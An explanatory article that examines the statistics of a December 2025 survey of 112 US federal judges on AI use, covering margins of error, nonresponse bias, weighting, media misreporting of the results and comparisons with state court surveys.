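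None of these reports shows that appeals judges use AI to decide cases or write opinions, but the judges may still depend on its output. For example, a Ninth Circuit judge who reads an AI transcription of a handwritten appeal could truthfully report never using AI.

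## What 112 replies from 502 judges can show

The survey's figures may differ from the true figures for all 1,738 judges on the researchers' list because of two kinds of error. Chance error arises because the researchers questioned a random sample rather than every judge, and a formula gives its likely size. Nonresponse bias arises when the judges who reply differ, on the matter in question, from those who don't, and no formula can give its size without the missing answers. The margin of error that Jaitley and colleagues publish, 9.0 percentage points either way, covers only chance error.

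### The margin of error

The standard error is the typical distance between a random sample's result and the true figure. For a share p among n people, it is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). With 112 judges and a result of 50%, that is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 112), or 4.725 percentage points. About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, which here is 1.96 × 4.725, or 9.26 points.

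That figure is slightly too large because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of judges. The 112 who replied are 6.4% of the 1,738 judges, and sampling error comes only from the rest. The correction for a small population multiplies the margin by √((1,738 − 112) ÷ (1,738 − 1)), or 0.968, which reduces it to 8.96 points. This rounds to the published 9.0.

The margin is largest for a result of 50% and shrinks toward 0% or 100%. It is 8.7 points for the 61.6% of respondents who had used a listed product. The table gives margins, calculated the same way, for four of the survey's main results.

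| Finding | Result | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Has used a listed product | 61.6% | 53% to 70% |
| Uses AI for at least one task | 49.1% | 40% to 58% |
| Uses AI for legal research | 30.0% | 22% to 38% |
| Uses a listed product at least weekly | 22.3% | 15% to 30% |

If the judges who replied are typical, most federal judges have probably used at least one of the products. Even if the replies are unbiased, the answers to the tasks question don't show whether most judges use AI for any particular task.

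It is a large assumption that the 112 judges who replied are typical. The margin-of-error formula is meant for a random draw from the list of 1,738, but the researchers drew 502 judges at random, and each of those judges decided whether to answer. If all 502 had replied, the margin of error for a result of 50% would have been 3.7 points, with no nonresponse bias.

### Results close to zero

The usual formula doesn't work for rare answers. Two of 110 judges (1.8%) reported drafting filed documents with AI, and the formula gives a range from −0.6% to 4.2%, even though a share of judges can't be negative.

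An exact interval avoids this by using the probabilities of small counts directly. If 6.4% of all federal judges drafted filed documents with AI, a random sample of 110 would contain about seven of them on average, and two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A higher share would make a count that low even less likely, so 6.4% is the upper end of the interval. The lower end is 0.2%, because at that share a sample would contain two or more such judges only 2.5% of the time.

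The interval runs from 0.2% to 6.4%, or from about four to about 111 of the 1,738 judges. It is slightly too wide because it omits the correction for a small population. Drafting rulings with AI was probably uncommon in December 2025, but chance alone could have made the published share less than a third of the true one.

No responding judge had used Harvey or Legora, but by the same method, up to 3.2% of federal judges, or about 56 people, could have used either one.

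### The 390 judges who did not reply

As with the appeals judges, the replies alone leave a wide range for the share who had used a listed product. Of the 502 judges, 69 reported using one, 43 replied but did not, and 390 did not reply. The share would be 13.7% (69 of 502) if none of the 390 had used one and 91.4% (459 of 502) if all of them had.

Neither extreme is plausible, because the 390 judges who did not reply surely include some who have tried ChatGPT and some who never have. The table also gives results for several less extreme assumptions.

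| Share of the 390 silent judges who use AI | Users among the 502 | Share of the 502 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 | 13.7% |
| 30.8% (half the rate of those who replied) | 189 | 37.6% |
| 46.7% | 251 | 50.0% |
| 61.6% (the same rate) | 309 | 61.6% |
| 80% | 381 | 75.9% |
| 100% | 459 | 91.4% |

The claim that most of the 502 judges have used AI is true only if at least 183 of those who did not reply have used it, which is more than 46.7% of them. That threshold is 15 points below the rate among the judges who replied, which leaves some room for error but not much.

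Because 78% of the judges didn't reply, the survey's result is off by 78% of any gap between those who replied and those who didn't. If the rate is 61.6% among judges who replied and 50% among those who didn't, for example, the gap is 11.6 points, and the true share among all 502 would be 52.6%, 9 points below the survey's figure. A gap of that size is ordinary, and the error it causes is about as large as the entire margin of error.

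The estimated share of judges who use AI depends on who chose to reply. If users were twice as likely to reply as non-users, the 69 replies from users and 43 from non-users would imply that about 31% of users and 15% of non-users replied, and that 44.5% of the 502 judges use AI. If non-users were twice as likely to reply, the share would be 76%. Users would no longer be a majority if they were about 1.6 times as likely to reply as non-users, which is plausible in a survey about AI.

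The finding that most judges don't use AI every week is much safer than the finding that most have used it. Only 25 of the 112 judges who replied (22%) use a listed product at least weekly. For most of the 502 to be weekly users, at least 227 of the 390 who didn't reply (58%) would have to be, and there is no obvious reason why frequent users would avoid the survey on that scale.

Drafting is somewhere in between. If a tenth of the 502 judges used AI to draft filed documents, one in eight of those who didn't answer that question would have to do so, about seven times the rate among those who answered. That would be a large gap, though judges would also have more reason to keep quiet about drafting than about any other use.

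We might have learned more from a smaller survey with more persistent follow-up. If the researchers had invited only 150 judges and got the same 112 answers, the margin of error would be the same, but the share among all those invited would have to be between 46% and 71%, however the other 38 would have answered. Getting three in four judges to answer would have taken phone calls and perhaps a request from a chief judge, which may not have been feasible for a small university team. People in senior positions often ignore surveys, and 22% is not a bad response rate for a cold email to federal judges in December.

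### Weighting the four kinds of judge

The four kinds of judge replied at very different rates.

| Kind of judge | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Margin of error at 50% | Judges on the list per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 | 33.7% | 16.7 points | 10 |
| Magistrate | 177 | 32 | 18.1% | 16.9 points | 19 |
| District | 182 | 43 | 23.6% | 14.4 points | 15 |
| Court of appeals | 51 | 6 | 11.8% | 39.4 points | 30 |

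(The preprint's limitations section swaps the magistrate and district rates.)

Differences this large between the groups would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Whether judges replied was therefore related to at least one of their characteristics, which makes it harder to assume that it was unrelated to all the others.

Bankruptcy judges were the most likely to reply, so they make up 28% of the responding judges but only 18% of the list. Reweighting corrects this by giving each kind of judge its share of the list. Of the responding judges, 64.5% of bankruptcy judges, 62.5% of magistrate judges, 53.5% of district judges and all six appeals judges had used a listed product. Applying those rates to the 319 bankruptcy, 612 magistrate, 630 district and 177 appeals judges on the list gives about 206, 383, 337 and 177 users, or 1,102 of 1,738 judges (63.4%).

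The weighted share is slightly above the unweighted 61.6%, but six appeals judges account for all of the increase. Each is weighted to represent about 30 appeals judges, and because all six use AI, the result counts all 177 appeals judges as users. Among the other 1,561 judges, who belong to the three groups with enough replies to be usable, the weighted share is 59.3%. The margin of error, which covers only chance, is a little over 9 points, so the lower end of the range is almost exactly 50%.

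Weekly use hardly changes. Its weighted figure is 22.1%, against 22.3% before.

Reweighting corrects for the overrepresentation of bankruptcy judges, but it assumes that the judges of each kind who replied resemble those who didn't. Of the 182 district judges invited, 23 AI users and 20 non-users replied, and 139 judges didn't. If users were twice as likely as non-users to reply, the true share of users among the 182 would be about 36%, but the reweighted calculation would still use 53.5%. The researchers can weight by kind of judge because they know it for everyone on the list, but they can't correct for this bias in the same way because they know AI use only for the judges who replied.

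### Who had a reason to reply

Jaitley and colleagues write that judges who use AI may have been more likely to reply, out of interest, or less likely, because they didn't want to reveal it. They conclude that without more data "it is difficult to say what effect" these and similar biases had. They are right that the effect can't be proven with the available data, but there are some clues about its direction.

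Judges interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, which would push up the reported rates of use. Judges read in the first sentence of the questionnaire's welcome page that the study was about "the use of artificial intelligence (AI) tools in the judiciary." A judge who has been testing CoCounsel has opinions to offer on that subject, while one who has never used AI would just answer "never" for each of twelve products.

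The best evidence that interest in the topic affected who replied is that four non-users emailed instead of filling in the form, which suggests they thought the questions weren't meant for them. Other judges who felt the same way may have deleted the invitation, since few people write to explain why they are skipping a survey, but four emails can't show how many did.

Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) tested this effect in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*. They worked from leverage-salience theory, in which a person's decision to take part depends on how much each feature of a survey matters to that person and how prominent the request makes it. The theory predicts that people cooperate more when the topic interests them, that payment weakens this tendency, and that the tendency can distort the results. Their experiment combined five survey topics with samples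 from five populations whose known characteristics related to those topics, under two payment conditions.

*Respondents’ Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) cites this line of work for the view that interest in a survey's topic raises participation, and treats that interest as a source of nonresponse error. The theory fits the judges' survey closely because the survey was entirely about AI, and the paper reporting it mentions no payment that might have drawn in uninterested judges.

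Reluctance to admit using AI would make its use look rarer than it is. The survey's welcome page told judges that the researchers would collect their email addresses. Despite the promise of confidentiality, a judge who had used ChatGPT on a ruling might not have wanted any record of saying so, weeks after two colleagues had to explain AI errors to the Senate. Such a judge could ignore the survey or answer "never." Ignoring it would add to nonresponse bias, but a false answer is a separate problem that a higher response rate wouldn't fix.

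This effect probably varies by use. Few judges would be ashamed of using Westlaw's AI research, which some courts supply. The survey is more likely to have undercounted drafting with AI, or any use of a public chatbot on a case, because judges may be reluctant to admit to it.

A third possibility is that judges with strong opinions about AI, for or against, were the most likely to reply. Judges who try AI now and then and have no strong view would then be underrepresented. This would affect the spread of answers more than the 61.6% share of users, because the extra enthusiasts and firm opponents would partly offset each other in that figure.

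The answers on outlook give this only limited support. LawNext reports that 13% of judges were very optimistic and 13.9% very concerned, so nearly three in four chose a milder option. But only 14.8% were neutral, and people with no view on a subject are the most likely to skip a survey about it.

Interest seems more likely than reluctance to have had the larger effect on the 61.6%, which would make the figure too high. Interest affects every non-user who saw no point in replying, while reluctance mainly affects judges with something awkward to report. But 43 judges who had never used a listed product did reply, and across the four kinds of judge, a higher response rate didn't go with more use. Appeals judges had the lowest response rate, and all six who replied were users. The argument for an overestimate is reasonable but far from conclusive.

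The researchers could test whether the 390 judges who didn't reply differ from the 112 who did. They sent three reminders, and judges who reply only after several reminders are often more like those who never reply than early responders are. If AI use fell steadily from the first replies to the last, the 390 probably use it less. The researchers could also use the Federal Judicial Center's biographical directory to check whether the district and appeals judges who replied were, for example, younger than those who didn't. The paper reports neither comparison.

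### Do low response rates mean biased results?

Survey researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from a low response rate like this survey's 22%. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, pooled 59 studies designed to measure bias from nonresponse. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, summarise that work and an earlier meta-analysis by Groves as concluding that nonresponse was not a good indicator of how biased a survey was overall.

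Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018) later found a different result in *Is there an association between survey characteristics and representativeness?*, a meta-analysis of 69 papers. Their abstract reports that surveys with higher response rates tended to have samples that more closely resembled the population.

Jabkowski and colleagues then examined 776 European surveys that ran between 1999 and 2020. Response rates fell over those years, but bias did not increase. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to trust the judges' survey, but it has a serious limit here. The researchers measured bias using respondents' sex, because they could work out its true distribution. Among couples who live together, for example, about half the respondents should be women. Sex has little to do with interest in a general social survey, whereas judges who use AI may be much more interested in a survey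 about it than judges who don't.

They also limit their conclusion to high-quality European surveys and warn against extending it past 2020, when many projects moved from interviewers to self-completed forms. US federal judges filled out the Northwestern survey themselves, five years later.

The studies can disagree because nonresponse bias depends on both the response rate and the covariance between people's answers and their chances of replying, a measure of how far the two move together. The bias equals the covariance divided by the average chance of replying. A survey with a 5% response rate is therefore unbiased if the covariance is zero. A low response rate magnifies any other covariance, and at an average of 22%, the bias is about 4.5 times the covariance.

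In the example where users are twice as likely to reply, the covariance is 0.038. Dividing it by the response rate of 0.223 gives a bias of 17 percentage points, which is the difference between the 44.5% of judges who would use AI in that case and the 61.6% of respondents who reported using it. The research on response rates shows that a 22% rate doesn't prove bias, but it can't rule out bias in this survey, because the covariance is unlikely to be zero when a topic attracts some people more than others.

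### From "responding judges" to "federal judges"

Linna told Northwestern Engineering that, subject to the limitations of any survey, a random sample provides "a good foundation for extrapolating our findings to the full population." The researchers did choose at random which judges to invite, but 78% of those judges did not reply, and the ones who did were not a random subset.

The paper slightly overstates its case in saying that the sample of 112 is large enough to suggest "some confidence that it is representative." A larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. If judges who use AI were twice as likely to reply as those who don't, inviting all 1,738 judges would have produced about 388 replies and a smaller margin of error, but the estimated share of AI users would have been just as far off.

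Elsewhere the authors are careful, and their executive summary uses the phrase "responding judges," but some news reports dropped the word "responding." A Reuters summary, carried in Ground News' *Majority of US federal judges are using AI, study finds* (2026), said 60% of all US federal judges "are using" AI. PYMNTS (2026) repeated this and called it a sign of "a notable shift." A single survey can't show a shift, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Bloomberg Government also attributed the 60% to federal judges in general, though it gave the number of replies further down.

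The 61.6% figure represents 69 of the judges who replied. Applied to the whole list, it would mean about 1,070 judges. Surveys are designed for this kind of extrapolation, but readers need the response rate to judge whether it is safe.

Other outlets kept the qualification. ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* referred to the judges who responded, and Axios wrote of 60% of 112 judges surveyed. LawNext left the qualification out of its headline and opening but included it in the body, along with the margin of error and the risk that judges with strong opinions had replied more often.

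### Other surveys of US judges

No other published survey from 2025 or 2026 can confirm the Northwestern figures, because the ones with comparable questions covered different people and selected them differently.

| Study | Who took part | How the researchers chose them | Main result on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, December 2025 | 112 federal judges | Random sample of 502 | 61.6% had used a listed product |
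| Thomson Reuters Institute, spring 2025 | 443 state and local judges and court staff | Online questionnaire, no response rate given | 17% said their court used generative AI |
| Thomson Reuters Institute, 2026 | 116 state and local judges and court staff | Online questionnaire, no response rate given | About half of judges and law clerks used AI for legal research |
| National Center for State Courts, autumn 2025 | 13 state and federal judges | Early adopters of AI | All 13 used it |

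The largest was *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025), which the Thomson Reuters Institute produced with help from a National Center for State Courts consortium. The institute is the research arm of the company behind Westlaw. Of the 443 people who answered, 260 were judges or law clerks. Seventeen percent of respondents said their court was using generative AI, another 17% said their court planned to within a year, and 70% said their court didn't allow employees to use AI tools for court business.

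The gap between that 17% and the federal 61.6% doesn't show that federal judges were far ahead. The state survey's question was about the court, and a judge who tries ChatGPT alone in chambers could truthfully say that the court doesn't use it. Several respondents may also have worked at the same large court, so 17% of respondents isn't necessarily 17% of courts. And the state survey took place eight months earlier, a long time for this technology.

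Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) did ask people about their own use of AI. An overwhelming majority said they already use it at work, mostly through public platforms such as ChatGPT. Drafting and editing were the most common uses, followed by legal research.

Both results differ from those of the federal survey, where Westlaw's AI research came first and few judges drafted anything with AI. Access to tools may explain part of the difference. So may the mix of respondents, because court administrators and office staff write many documents that aren't rulings. About half of the judges and law clerks research with AI, compared with 30.0% of federal judges, while 39.8% of federal judges said that others in their chambers do. But judges and clerks were only some of the 116 people the institute surveyed. Even if all 116 had been judges, the margin of error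 would be 9 points, and people who chose to answer an online questionnaire on court technology may be keener on the technology than their colleagues.

The two state surveys also show that comparisons across years can be unreliable when the respondents and questions change. In 2025, adding the courts already using generative AI to those planning to, the institute expected barely a third of respondents' courts to be using it a year later. In the 2026 survey, just over 10% of respondents said their court had integrated AI tools into its operations or workflows. Courts probably didn't abandon AI between the surveys. "Integrated" is a stricter test than "using," and the second survey had about a quarter as many respondents.

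The 13 interviews had a different purpose. Amy Cyphert, a law professor who co-wrote the report on them, said in WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026) that people had been discussing AI in the abstract without much data on how judges used it. Choosing early adopters suited that purpose, because a judge who has never used AI can't describe how it works in chambers. According to the National Center for State Courts, the 13 served in ten states and ranged from trial judges to chief justices, and each interview lasted an hour. An hour allows for detail that a five-minute form can't collect.

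Law360 nevertheless called the project a "survey" and opened its report by saying that every participating judge uses generative AI. The researchers' choice of whom to interview guaranteed that result. A margin of error would not have exposed the problem, because the exact formula, applied to 13 users out of 13, gives 95% confidence that at least 75% of all judges use AI.
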